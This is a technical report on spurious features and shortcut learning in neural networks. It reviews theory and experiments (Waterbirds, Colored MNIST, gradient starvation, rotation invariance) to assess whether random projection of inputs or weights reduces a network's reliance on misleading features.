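# Random projection of inputs or weights as a defence against spurious features in neural networks

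## Spurious features, random projections and the proposed defence

A neural network learns to classify by gradient descent, which adjusts its weights step by step until its answers match the labels in a set of training examples. Several properties of the input may predict those labels well enough, and early in training the network often comes to rely on one that stops predicting the label once the network is in use. Random projection is a proposed defence that either multiplies the inputs by a matrix of random numbers or restricts weight changes to a few randomly chosen directions, to prevent the network from relying on the misleading property.

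Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, created an example by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of either water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). The task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds were on water and 95% of the landbirds were on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, classified every training image correctly and averaged 97.3% accuracy on new images, but its accuracy was only 60.0% on one of the four combinations of bird and background, where random guessing would score 50%.

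The background is a *spurious feature*, a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where the model will be used. The bird's own appearance is the *core feature*, which predicts the label in both. The spurious feature agrees with the label in the *majority groups* (waterbirds on water and landbirds on land) but not in the *minority groups* (waterbirds on land and landbirds on water). *Worst-group accuracy* is accuracy on the group where the model does worst, usually a minority group, and here it is 60.0%. This failure barely lowers the average because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set, where one image in twenty belongs to a minority group. A classifier that used only the background would score about 95% on that average and zero on both minority groups.

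Which feature counts as spurious depends on what the classifier is for. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with the same birds. If the aim were to classify habitats, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the distraction. The training procedure receives only images and labels, which don't mark the background as the wrong feature to use. A random matrix doesn't contain this information either, so suppressing the spurious feature while preserving the core one must rely on some other difference between them. The difference usually proposed is that spurious features are easier to learn.

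### Simplicity and availability

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest predictive feature and neglect others. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if a single threshold separates the positive examples from the negative ones, and four if positive and negative examples alternate in five bands.

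They then built datasets with one simple feature and many banded ones, each of which could predict the label perfectly by itself. To see which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values across examples, which removes its link to the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the banded features at once had no effect. The networks could learn the bands, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple feature was missing from the data. More surprisingly, the networks still used the simple feature when it predicted the label only 95% of the time and the seven-band features stayed perfect, so their test accuracy stuck at about 95%.

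That is strong evidence about synthetic data, but the evidence is weaker for photographs. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that real spurious features are simple, and *Navigating Shortcuts* cites work in which models took the shortcut even though it was not inherently easier to learn.

A more general way to describe the problem separates two quantities. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call them *predictivity*, how reliably a feature indicates the label, and *availability*, how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. Their synthetic data make both adjustable. Each example starts from two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the shortcut and $z_c$ for the core feature, and the predictivity of each is the probability that its sign matches the label. The input is a vector of 100 numbers,

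$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are randomly drawn directions of length one and the factors $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set how loudly each feature comes through. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut more available and leaves its predictivity alone. (A second way to lower availability is to bury a feature under layers of a random nonlinear network, so that recovering it takes more work.)

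The two features are correlated, so even an ideal classifier would rely on the shortcut a little. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more the networks relied on it than an ideal classifier would. When both features were 90% predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. Amplifying the shortcut 64 times relative to the core feature was enough to make them rely more on the shortcut even when it was 85% predictive and the core feature 90%. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units produced it, and more layers increased it.

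The same thing happened with images. When the two features were the colours of a circle and a square, a ResNet-18 relied more on the colour of whichever shape covered more pixels, even when that colour predicted the label less reliably. Hermann and colleagues suggest that networks may rely on image backgrounds because backgrounds are large. A feature's availability can thus come from its size as well as from its simplicity in Shah's sense.

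### The test beds

Four datasets recur in experiments on spurious features. One is Waterbirds, the set of bird photographs. Sagawa and colleagues also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, with hair colour (blond or dark) as the label and gender as the spurious feature. Of its 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men. Standard training reached 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% on the worst group, which is below chance.

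*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced Colored MNIST, which is built from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Digits 0 to 4 get one label and 5 to 9 the other, and a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so a classifier that recognised every digit correctly would score 75%. Each image is also coloured red or green. Colour matches the label for 80% of the images in one part of the training data and 90% in the other, but for only 10% in the test data. A network trained in the standard way scored 87.4% on the training data and 17.1% on the test data. A network given the same images in grey scored 73.0% on the test data.

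Shah and colleagues built the MNIST-CIFAR pairs by placing a digit above a small photograph from the CIFAR-10 collection. One class is always a 0 above a car, and the other is always a 1 above a truck. Either half predicts the label almost perfectly. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone. Four different image networks trained on the pairs used only the digit, and shuffling the photographs had no effect on their output. The digit is spurious by definition in this experiment, and it becomes misleading only when the experimenter breaks its link to the label at test time.

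These datasets pose two different problems. In Colored MNIST, colour is the better predictor throughout training, so any method that minimises training error should use it, with or without a bias towards simple features. In the MNIST-CIFAR pairs, and in Waterbirds to the extent that a bird's appearance settles its label, the core feature predicts at least as well as the spurious one, so a network that relies on the spurious feature must do so because that feature is more available. A defence that only evened out availability could therefore help with the MNIST-CIFAR pairs but still leave the network relying on colour in Colored MNIST.

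### Random projection

The random projection of an input $x$ made of $d$ numbers is $Rx$, where $R$ is a $k \times d$ matrix whose entries are independent random draws with mean 0 and variance $1/k$, typically from a normal distribution. $Rx$ has $k$ numbers, usually far fewer than $d$. Each is a sum over the whole input with its own random weights, so none corresponds to a particular pixel.

The variance of $1/k$ keeps lengths right on average. The square of each output number averages $\|x\|^2/k$, where $\|x\|$ is the length of $x$, and $k$ such squares add up to $\|x\|^2$. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, which dates from 1984, says something much stronger. Freksen (2021), in *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms*, states it for any finite set of $n$ points and any tolerance $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1: there is a map $f$ into $k$ dimensions, with $k$ proportional to $\varepsilon^{-2}\log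 n$, such that for every pair of points $x$ and $y$ in the set

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\|x-y\|^2 \;\le\; \|f(x)-f(y)\|^2 \;\le\; (1+\varepsilon)\,\|x-y\|^2 .$$

A random $R$ will serve as $f$ with high probability. The chance that $R$ distorts the length of one fixed vector by more than the tolerance shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows, so a large enough $k$ makes it smaller than $1/n^2$. There are fewer than $n^2/2$ pairs of points, so with probability greater than $1/2$, $R$ distorts none of the differences between them by more than the tolerance. Adding rows to $R$ raises this probability.

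By the lemma, the projection preserves the distances between all the points at once, to within a small percentage. It also preserves dot products, which measure how far two vectors point the same way, up to an error of $\varepsilon\|x\|\|y\|$. The required $k$ does not depend on $d$, and one can draw $R$ without looking at the data. A sufficient value is $k = 8\ln n/(\varepsilon^2 - 2\varepsilon^3/3)$. For the 4,795 training images of Waterbirds and a tolerance of 20% on squared distances, this is roughly 1,960 dimensions, whereas a colour image 224 pixels square holds 150,528 numbers. The projection does not keep neighbouring pixels next to each other, which matters for networks that scan an image patch by patch.

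Freksen notes that the literature calls matrices like $R$ projections, even though they are not projections in the geometric sense, because the rows of a matrix with independent normal entries are not exactly orthogonal.

### Four forms of the defence

The simplest form is a fixed projection of the inputs, in which $R$ is drawn once before training and the network receives $Rx$ instead of $x$ during both training and use. The doctoral thesis *Random Projection in Deep Neural Networks* (Wójcik, 2018) adds such a layer in front of deep networks so that they can handle sparse data with millions of input dimensions using a manageable amount of computation.

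A redrawn projection of the inputs uses a new $R$ for each batch of examples, so weights that suit one matrix are of little use under the next. The drawback is that the network's output for a given input varies with the draw, unless one averages over several draws. Random projection has also been used to defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered imperceptibly to force an error. *Adversarial Robustness via Random Projection Filters* (2023) builds random projection into the network's filters for this purpose.

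A frozen random first layer does the scrambling inside the network. It keeps its random starting weights, and training changes only the later layers. Unlike a plain projection, this layer applies a nonlinear function to its outputs, and it can have more outputs than inputs. If training changes only the output layer, the result is a *random-feature model*. Theorists like this model because they can vary its number of parameters independently of the input dimension and the number of examples, and *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) uses it for that reason. A design in *Element-wise Modulation of Random Matrices for Efficient Neural Layers* (2025) keeps a layer's random matrix fixed and trains only scaling vectors around it, which cuts the parameter count by up to two orders of magnitude.

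Random-subspace training leaves the inputs alone and restricts the weights. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, write the network's full list of $D$ weights as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P\,\varphi,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the random starting point, $P$ is a fixed random matrix with $D$ rows and only $m$ columns, and training adjusts nothing but the $m$ numbers in $\varphi$. Surprisingly few are enough. A network with 199,210 weights reached 90% of its normal performance on MNIST with 750 adjustable numbers. Here too one can redraw the matrix. Gressmann, Eaton-Rosen and Luschi (2020), in *Improving Neural Network Training in Low Dimensional Random Bases*, did so at every step and got better accuracy than with a fixed subspace of the same size.

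Wójcik wanted to reduce the computation needed for training, Li and colleagues wanted to measure how hard a problem is, and Gressmann and colleagues wanted a more efficient optimiser. None of them studied spurious features directly, so any conclusions about those features must be inferred from their results.

### The case for the defence

A network may learn the background of a bird photograph before the bird because the background lies along a particular direction in input space, or in a few particular coordinates, where gradient descent makes quick progress from the first steps. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) provides some evidence consistent with this. It defines simplicity bias as the dependence of a network's output on only a low-dimensional projection of its input. It proves that when a single direction separates the classes, a network with one hidden layer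 depends mainly on that direction, however many other, more complex features the data contain. It also finds a similar dependence on few directions in networks trained on waterbirds and landbirds.

A random matrix would then mix the favoured direction with all the others. No single input number would encode the background any longer, so the network would have to combine many numbers to detect it, as it already does for the bird, and the spurious feature would lose its advantage. The core feature should lose very little information, because by the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, images that were far apart stay far apart after the projection.

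Removing a spurious feature's lead, even a brief one, could matter a good deal if early learning shapes later learning. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves for a small network that the spurious feature grows first and then suppresses the core one. The essay *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* argues more generally that where training is sensitive to its own history, early interventions can greatly affect how the final model behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

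*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) trains a network, finds the dominant directions in its weights, and trains again while blocking movement along them. In a case of extreme simplicity bias, this forced the network to learn features it had ignored. The blocked directions are chosen, not random, so the result supports random projection only by analogy, but it does show that blocking directions can change which features a network learns.

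There is a separate argument for the versions of the defence that act on weights. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that the early layers of image networks contribute mostly to encoding the spurious feature, while the deep layers contribute mostly to forgetting the core feature. Freezing an early layer would prevent it from learning to specialise in spurious features such as backgrounds. But the paper also finds that the problem is spread throughout the network, so freezing the first layer would solve at most part of it.

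Random projection is attractive in practice because it requires no group labels and a random matrix is very easy to generate. Sagawa and colleagues' own remedy requires a group label for each training image, so someone must already have identified and labelled the spurious feature. The argument for random projection does assume that the feature's head start comes from its direction or coordinate, and not from a property that a random matrix preserves, such as the feature's size.

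## Why gradient descent settles early on a spurious feature

In a small enough learning problem, one can follow every weight from the start of training and see where the spurious feature gains its early advantage. LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed such a problem, in which each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$. The core feature is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two numbers. The label $y$ is $+1$ if they differ and $-1$ if they are the same, so $y=-x_1x_2$. The third number, $x_3$, is the spurious feature. It equals $y$ in most examples and $-y$ in a share $q$ of them, which make up the minority groups. The remaining $d-3$ numbers are noise.

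Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ predicts the label on its own, so a network must learn to combine them, but it can use $x_3$ directly.

### The head start in the XOR model

The network has one hidden layer of $p$ neurons:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j \max(0,\; w_j\cdot x).$$

Neuron $j$ has a list of input weights $w_j$ and one output weight $a_j$, all small and random at the start. The ReLU function, $\max(0,\cdot)$, makes the neuron inactive on any input $x$ for which $w_j\cdot x$ is negative. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both layers together, using a fresh batch of examples at every step.

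While the weights are small, the output is close to zero for every input, and the gradient pushes each neuron towards whatever correlates with the label among the examples that activate it. In almost any such set of examples, $x_3$ correlates strongly with the label. The XOR combination hardly does, unless the neuron happens to lean towards it already. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the neuron's weight on $x_3$ and its component along the XOR direction grow at each step by about

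$$\eta\,(|w_{\text{spurious}}|+\theta)\qquad\text{and at most}\qquad \eta\,(|w_{\text{core}}|+\theta/\sqrt{d}),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\theta$ the initial size of the weights. Both can grow exponentially, and at similar rates. The difference is the constant push, which is $\sqrt d$ times smaller for the core feature. With 10,000 input numbers, that is a factor of 100.

Training then goes through three phases. In a very short first phase, each neuron's weight on $x_3$ takes on the same sign as its output weight. In the second, that weight grows exponentially until the network's answer is the value of $x_3$. Up to this point, the network learns the core feature slowly, but nothing impedes that learning. The third phase takes up most of the training. As the network classifies the majority examples with growing confidence, the spurious weight grows more slowly and the gradient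 for the core feature becomes exponentially small.

The main theorem covers a training run of roughly $\log(d)/\eta$ steps, which would be enough to learn XOR if $x_3$ were noise. With high probability, accuracy at the end of the run tends to 1 on the majority groups and to 0 on the minority groups as $d$ grows. The theorem requires small initial weights, large batches and a minority share that shrinks faster than $1/\log d$, so in the limit the training data contain almost no minority examples. Only the analysis of the last phase needs that condition on the minority share. The early takeover by $x_3$ happens at any constant share below one half. (The proof also holds for rotated data.)

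A simulation with $d=100$, a minority share of 0.1, ten neurons and batches of 5,000 examples followed the same course. The spurious weights rose quickly and then kept growing slowly, while the core components stayed heavily suppressed.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion about SGD. It treats training examples as players that reinforce different parts of the network, and finds that gradient descent on the full dataset favours shortcuts while the noise of small batches favours core features. The two results may well be compatible, because the XOR theorem requires batches large enough for their gradients to be close to those of the full data distribution, and the game-theoretic result assumes that the network already contains separate parts specialised for each feature.

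### Early alignment

The takeover in the XOR model is an instance of a more general effect. In networks with small initial weights, neurons first change direction and then grow. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, analysed this effect for networks with one hidden layer and a wide range of datasets. The gradient on a neuron's input weights is proportional to its output weight, which is tiny at first, so the input weights change slowly. But because the input weights are tiny too, a small change is enough to turn them in a new direction. Growing to a useful size takes much longer, because the growth is exponential and starts from almost nothing.

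The neurons also turn towards only a few directions. For the squared-error loss, the direction in which a neuron turns depends on the average of the inputs that activate it, each multiplied by its label. As the neuron turns, some inputs stop activating it and others start, which changes the average, until the neuron points along its own average or directly against it. In the cases researchers have worked out, few directions meet this condition. XOR without a spurious feature has four, and the smallest network that solves XOR has four neurons. When $x_3$ also predicts the label, the neurons line up with $x_3$ instead.

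Alignment can permanently prevent a network from fitting its training data. Boursier and Flammarion demonstrate this with a regression task with three data points arranged in a V, for example inputs $-0.95$, $0$ and $0.95$ with targets $1$, $0.1$ and $1$. Two ReLU neurons can fit these points exactly, one for each arm of the V. But the data have only one direction for neurons to align with, and a neuron pointing that way is active on all three points. Every neuron with a positive output weight either turns in that direction or never becomes active. Together these neurons act as a single neuron, whose output on these points must lie on a straight line.

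Training then finds the best straight line, here a flat one at a height of $0.7$, and stops. Neurons with negative output weights could bend the line, but adding any of them would increase the error, so they stay small. The network never fits the data, no matter how many neurons it has or how long it trains.

This result depends on using the squared-error loss and plain ReLU neurons, and on each output weight starting at least as large as its neuron's input weights. Without that last condition, training on the same three points succeeds. Boursier and Flammarion expect similar failures in classification but have not proved them. The example contains no spurious feature, but it shows that early alignment alone can stop a network from learning something it has ample capacity to represent.

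Boursier and Flammarion's later paper, *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2025), describes a case where the same failure improves predictions on new data. The true relationship is linear with added noise. When the number of examples is large enough, on the order of $d^3\log d$, a network of any width ends up close to the best linear fit and does not fit the noise. Early alignment thus favours simple solutions whether or not they are right, and a defence that disrupted it could lose some of this benefit.

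### Dominant directions in the data

A feature can also gain a head start because the inputs vary more along its direction than along others. The standard model is a *spiked covariance*, in which the inputs are random with equal variance in every direction except one, $v$, which has extra variance $\kappa$. Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data*, asked when such a spike helps a network to learn. In their task the label is $y=g(u\cdot x)$ plus noise, for some function $g$, and the network has to find the direction $u$. Without a spike, the number of examples needed grows as $d^s$, where $s$ (here 3 or more) measures how hard $g$ is to learn by gradient-based training.

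In a common simplified form of training that keeps the weights at a fixed length, a moderate spike exactly along $u$ prevents the neuron from learning $u$, although one would expect it to help. The neuron's overlap with $u$ never rises above about $1/\sqrt d$, roughly that of a random direction. The squared-error loss includes a term for the size of the network's output, which is largest along the spike, so this term pushes the neuron away from $u$. Dividing by the spread of the neuron's input signal removes the push. This is close to batch normalisation, a standard component of deep networks.

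With that correction the spike helps, by an amount that depends on its size and its alignment with the target. Suppose $s=4$ and the overlap between $v$ and $u$ is $d^{-1/4}$. In the most efficient version of the method, the number of examples needed grows as $d^4$ if $\kappa$ is $d^{0.2}$, which is no better than with no spike. It grows as $d^{3.1}$ if $\kappa$ is $d^{0.4}$, and as $d^{2.2}$ if $\kappa$ is $d^{0.6}$.

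Alignment matters because a freshly initialised neuron has only a tiny overlap with $u$, and that overlap determines how strong its first gradients are. A spike amplifies the neuron's overlap with $v$, which helps to the extent that $v$ points towards $u$, so a moderately strong direction unrelated to the label gives no head start. A spurious feature such as an image background is plausibly both strong and aligned, since it accounts for much of the variation between images and correlates with the label in the training data.

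That last step is an inference, because Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues did not study spurious features. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) places a core and a spurious feature in a spiked covariance model and proves that the network learns the spurious one faster early in training. The proof covers the neural tangent kernel regime, an approximation in which the weights barely move from their starting values. So a network can learn a spurious feature faster than a core one even when its hidden layers learn almost nothing, and preventing feature learning would not be enough to remove that difference.

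### Gradient starvation

A head start would matter less if the core feature could simply catch up. The usual loss functions for classification make catching up difficult. Let an example's *margin* $m$ be the network's output multiplied by the label, so that a positive margin means a correct answer and a large one means a confident answer. The logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and the example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to

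$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.12 at a margin of 2, and 0.018 at a margin of 4. If the background alone gives a photograph a margin of 4, the photograph contributes about 1/28 as much to the gradient as it did at the start. The reduction applies to every weight, including those that could have been trained to recognise the bird.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues formalised this effect and analysed it in a linearised network with several features of different strengths. They proved that, under certain assumptions, strengthening one feature reduces how well the network learns another, even if the other's strength stays the same. In their example, one feature's strength is fixed at 2, and as the other's increases from 2 to 8, the network learns the stronger feature faster and stops learning the weaker one. They attribute the problem to overconfidence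 and propose a penalty on large outputs.

Minority examples counteract the starvation. If the network relies on the spurious feature alone, a majority example has a margin of $m$ and a minority example has a margin of $-m$. As $m$ grows, each majority example contributes less to the gradient and each minority example contributes more. The spurious feature stops growing when the two groups' total contributions balance, at $m=\log\frac{1-q}{q}$, where $q$ is the minority share. For a minority share of 5%, as in Waterbirds, this margin is 2.9.

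Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, calculated the gradient that remains for the core feature at that point. It is $4q(1-q)$ times what it would be if the spurious feature did not correlate with the label. That is 19% for a minority share of 5%, about 4% for a share of 1%, and zero if there are no minority examples.

### How complexity and correlation affect the delay

Qiu and colleagues also measured how long networks take to learn the core feature. Their inputs were again lists of $+1$s and $-1$s. In one set of experiments, both features were *parities*, meaning products of several input numbers. XOR is a parity of two numbers, up to its sign, and each additional number makes a parity much harder to learn. They could therefore vary the spurious feature's complexity separately from the strength of its correlation with the label. They trained a network with 100 hidden neurons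 on fresh examples throughout and recorded when its answers reached a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature on balanced data.

Simpler spurious features delayed learning of the core feature more. The gradients at the start of training help explain this, since they shrink by a factor of roughly $\sqrt n$ for each number added to a parity, where $n$ is the length of the input. If the core feature is a product of ten numbers and the spurious one a product of four, the core feature's initial gradient is smaller by a factor on the order of $n^3$. But even spurious features almost as complex as the core one slowed learning substantially.

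The delay changed little with the strength of the correlation up to a threshold, then rose sharply. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because the spurious feature's initial gradient exceeds the core feature's only once the correlation is strong enough, and because neurons that have specialised in a strongly correlated feature are hard to retrain.

They also found two cases in which the network does not learn the spurious feature first. One involved *staircase functions*, which add up products of increasing length, so that learning the short products helps with the longer ones. When both features were of this type, the network learned them at the same time. It did the same with a pair of image features that were closer in difficulty than those in the usual test sets. An early takeover is therefore typical when the spurious feature is much simpler than the other, as it is in most benchmarks,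 but it does not always happen. A defence that works by blocking an early takeover would help less in cases like these two.

### The amount of data

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the choice between features by the size of the dataset. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description has two parts, the rule itself and the corrections needed where the rule predicts badly:

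$$\text{total cost} = \text{cost of the rule} + N\times\text{average cost of corrections per example},$$

where $N$ is the number of examples. To take invented numbers, suppose that a colour rule costs 500 bits and a digit rule 3,000, and that the colour rule needs an extra half a bit of correction per example. The colour rule is cheaper below 5,000 examples and the digit rule above.

To test this, they trained networks on a version of Colored MNIST with datasets of different sizes. They estimated the complexity of each rule by training a network on that feature alone and adding up its excess errors until it learned the feature. The predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976. Real networks switched gradually, however, and used both features near the crossover. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network learns it from few examples,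 so the theory predicts which feature a network will use but does not explain why some features are easier to learn.

More data did not always help. Marty and colleagues added a watermark to each digit image, drawn from a set of random patterns that differed between parts of the training data. The watermarks were hard to learn but improved the predictions. Networks made little use of them when data were scarce, but with more data they came to rely on the watermarks and less on the digit. A spurious feature can therefore be more complex than the core one, in which case a bias towards simplicity protects the network from it.

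Experiments on text classifiers suggest that a network's preferences among features are fairly stable. Researchers took 37 features of text, such as its language, its formality and whether it contains a falsehood, and trained classifiers on data in which two of them always coincided. When all the code was in Spanish and all the prose in English, a fine-tuned language model learned to distinguish Spanish from English rather than code from prose. A single strength score for each feature predicted which one a classifier would learn in 92.4% of pairs not used to set the scores. For linear classifiers trained on the model's internal activations, the figure was 96.5%.

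In the linear classifiers, a feature's strength was close to the size of the average change it made to the activations. In fine-tuning, strength matched this size much less closely, so size does not fully explain a feature's availability once the whole network is training. The work is exploratory, and in a few pairs the stronger feature became the weaker one when the researchers reversed which values of the two features went together. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest features, which is a concern for anyone training classifiers to detect them.

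### Delay and permanent loss

In most of these experiments with fresh data and some minority examples, the networks did learn the core feature, but late. Qiu and colleagues found that their networks eventually learned it perfectly even with a correlation strength of 0.99, where only one example in a hundred contradicts the spurious feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar report similar preliminary evidence for XOR. In simulations with a larger constant minority share, the weights on $x_3$ first grew and then shrank, and several neurons learned the XOR feature after about 500 steps.

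Both teams found that the network retained the spurious feature when it learned the core one. Some neurons continued to represent the spurious feature while others came to represent the core feature. This separation helps explain why retraining only the last layer on balanced data can repair a network. Qiu and colleagues saw the spurious feature fade only when the correlation was weak, with the two features agreeing in about 60% of examples.

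The delay can be very long, though. In a simplified calculation for a single neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar find that the core feature grows exponentially at the rate

$$2q(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

The rate is 0.40 for a minority share of 10%, 0.09 for 1% and 0.014 for 0.1%, so the core feature needs roughly 30 times as long to overtake at 0.1% as at 10%. This time grows without bound as the minority share approaches zero. Their theorem about vanishing minority groups is consistent with this, since it proves only that the core feature is missing after a training run of a certain length and leaves open whether further training could recover it.

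Several things can permanently prevent a network from learning the core feature. If the spurious feature is perfectly correlated with the label, as in the MNIST-CIFAR pairs, no example contradicts it and the gradient for the core feature keeps shrinking towards zero. Early alignment can also prevent a network from reaching a better solution, as in the example of three points in a V. Qiu and colleagues add that a small network may run out of neurons, because those that have specialised in the spurious feature no longer respond to the core one.

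The experiments in which networks always learned the core feature eventually used an unlimited supply of new examples. When data were limited, Qiu and colleagues found that a slower start in learning the core feature led to worse final performance. Memorisation is a likely reason. Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds network, for instance, fitted even the few training images of waterbirds on land. Once a network has memorised such images, they too have large margins and stop contributing to the gradient.

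If the network would eventually learn the core feature, a defence only has to make that happen sooner, and longer training or more minority examples might work as well as a random projection. If the network would never learn it, the defence has to act before the neurons align or restore a gradient that has nearly vanished. A random projection fixed before training can only act before the neurons align, and it works only if it reduces the spurious feature's initial advantage over the core feature.

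## What theory says a random projection does to a spurious feature

A random projection mixes the input numbers and, if $k$ is smaller than $d$, also discards information. The defence is meant to work mainly through the mixing, which should make the spurious feature harder to pick out. A random rotation tests this idea on its own, because it mixes the numbers thoroughly and discards nothing. For one standard kind of network, applying a random rotation does not change what training produces.

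### Random rotations

A rotation here means multiplication by an orthogonal matrix $U$, which preserves all lengths and angles. Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid (2020), in *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network*, call a training procedure rotation invariant if

$$\hat y(Ux \mid XU^\top, y) = \hat y(x \mid X, y),$$

where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs, $y$ holds their labels, and $\hat y(x \mid X,y)$ is the trained model's prediction for a new input $x$. In words, rotating the training inputs and the new input in the same way leaves the prediction unchanged. If the starting weights are random, the two sides need only have the same probability distribution.

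They prove that a neural network is a rotation-invariant learner under four conditions:

- The first layer is fully connected, so each of its neurons has a weight for every input number.
- The first layer's starting weights are zero or come from a distribution with no preferred direction, such as independent normal draws of equal variance.
- Gradient descent trains the first layer.
- The later layers receive the input only through the first layer.

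The proof compares two training runs, one on the original data and one with both the inputs and the first layer's starting weights rotated by $U$. A first-layer neuron computes $w\cdot x$, and $(Uw)\cdot(Ux)=w\cdot x$, so the later layers receive the same numbers in both runs. The gradient for $w$ on one example is $x$ times a number that depends on the input only through these dot products. In the rotated run, the gradient is therefore the same number times $Ux$, so after this step, and by the same reasoning after every later one, the first-layer weights are still $U$ times those of the original run. Since $Uw$ is as likely a starting point as $w$, training from a random start on rotated data gives the same distribution of predictions as training from a random start on the original data.

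Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) show in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* that momentum, changing step sizes and a penalty on the squared weights all preserve this property, whatever the network's depth or width.

A fully connected network already mixes all the input numbers in its first layer, which is why the intuition behind the defence is wrong. A newly initialised neuron can detect a feature spread over all the numbers as easily as a feature of the same strength stored in one. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that every part of their analysis of the XOR model is rotationally invariant, so the spurious feature takes over in the same way after any rotation. In the synthetic data of Hermann and colleagues, both features lay in random directions from the start, and the networks still relied too much on the more available one.

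### From rotations to projections

The argument extends, approximately, to projections that reduce the number of dimensions. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, prove that a network with this kind of first layer can use the inputs only through the dot products between pairs of examples. If $Z$ holds the first layer's outputs on the training examples and $K$ is the table of their dot products, each training step changes $Z$ by

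$$-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial Z}\,K,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $L$ the loss. The inputs do not appear anywhere else in the update.

By the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a random projection $R$ to enough dimensions changes each dot product between inputs only slightly. Training on $Rx$ is therefore equivalent to training on $x$ with small random errors in $K$, the matrix of these dot products. No theorem guarantees that the trained network will be similar, since a long training run could amplify the errors. But because they are random, there is no reason to expect them to favour the core feature.

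For a linear model trained on squared error, Wadia and colleagues give the speed of learning explicitly. The weight along the data's $i$-th principal direction follows

$$w_i(t)=e^{-\lambda_i t}\,w_i(0)+\left(1-e^{-\lambda_i t}\right)w_i^*,$$

where $w_i^*$ is its final value and $\lambda_i$ measures how much the data vary along that direction. If the spurious feature is three times as strong as the core feature, its $\lambda$ is nine times as large and the model learns it nine times as fast. A rotation changes the directions but leaves every $\lambda_i$ as it was.

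Whitening, which rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions, does remove this head start, but it also removes information. Wadia and colleagues prove that if the inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are examples, whitening the training and test data together leaves a fully connected network unable to generalise at all. Waterbirds easily meets this condition, since each image has far more dimensions than there are training images.

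### Which feature comes out stronger

A projection to very few dimensions greatly distorts lengths, so by luck it might make the core feature longer than the spurious one. The calculation below derives the probability of this from the definition of $R$ and is original to this report.

Suppose the spurious feature lies along a direction $u_s$ with strength 3, and the core feature lies along an orthogonal direction $u_c$ with strength 1. After projection their strengths are $3\|Ru_s\|$ and $\|Ru_c\|$. The entries of $R$ are independent normal draws with variance $1/k$, so $\|Ru_s\|^2$ and $\|Ru_c\|^2$ are independent, and each is a chi-square variable with $k$ degrees of freedom (a sum of $k$ squared standard normal draws) divided by $k$. The core feature comes out stronger if

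$$\|Ru_c\|^2 > 9\,\|Ru_s\|^2 .$$

The ratio of the two squared lengths has an F distribution with $k$ and $k$ degrees of freedom, which gives these probabilities:

| Dimensions kept ($k$) | Chance that the core feature comes out stronger | Typical overlap between the two features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.71 |
| 4 | 2.8% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.32 |

When a spurious feature leads by 3 to 1, a random projection is as likely to widen the lead beyond 9 to 1 as to reverse it, because it rescales the two features by random factors with the same distribution. Half of all draws increase the lead. Reversal is less likely when the initial lead is larger. At 64 to 1, the amplification in Hermann and colleagues' experiment, the chance of a reversal is about 1% for $k=1$ and 1 in 4,097 for $k=2$.

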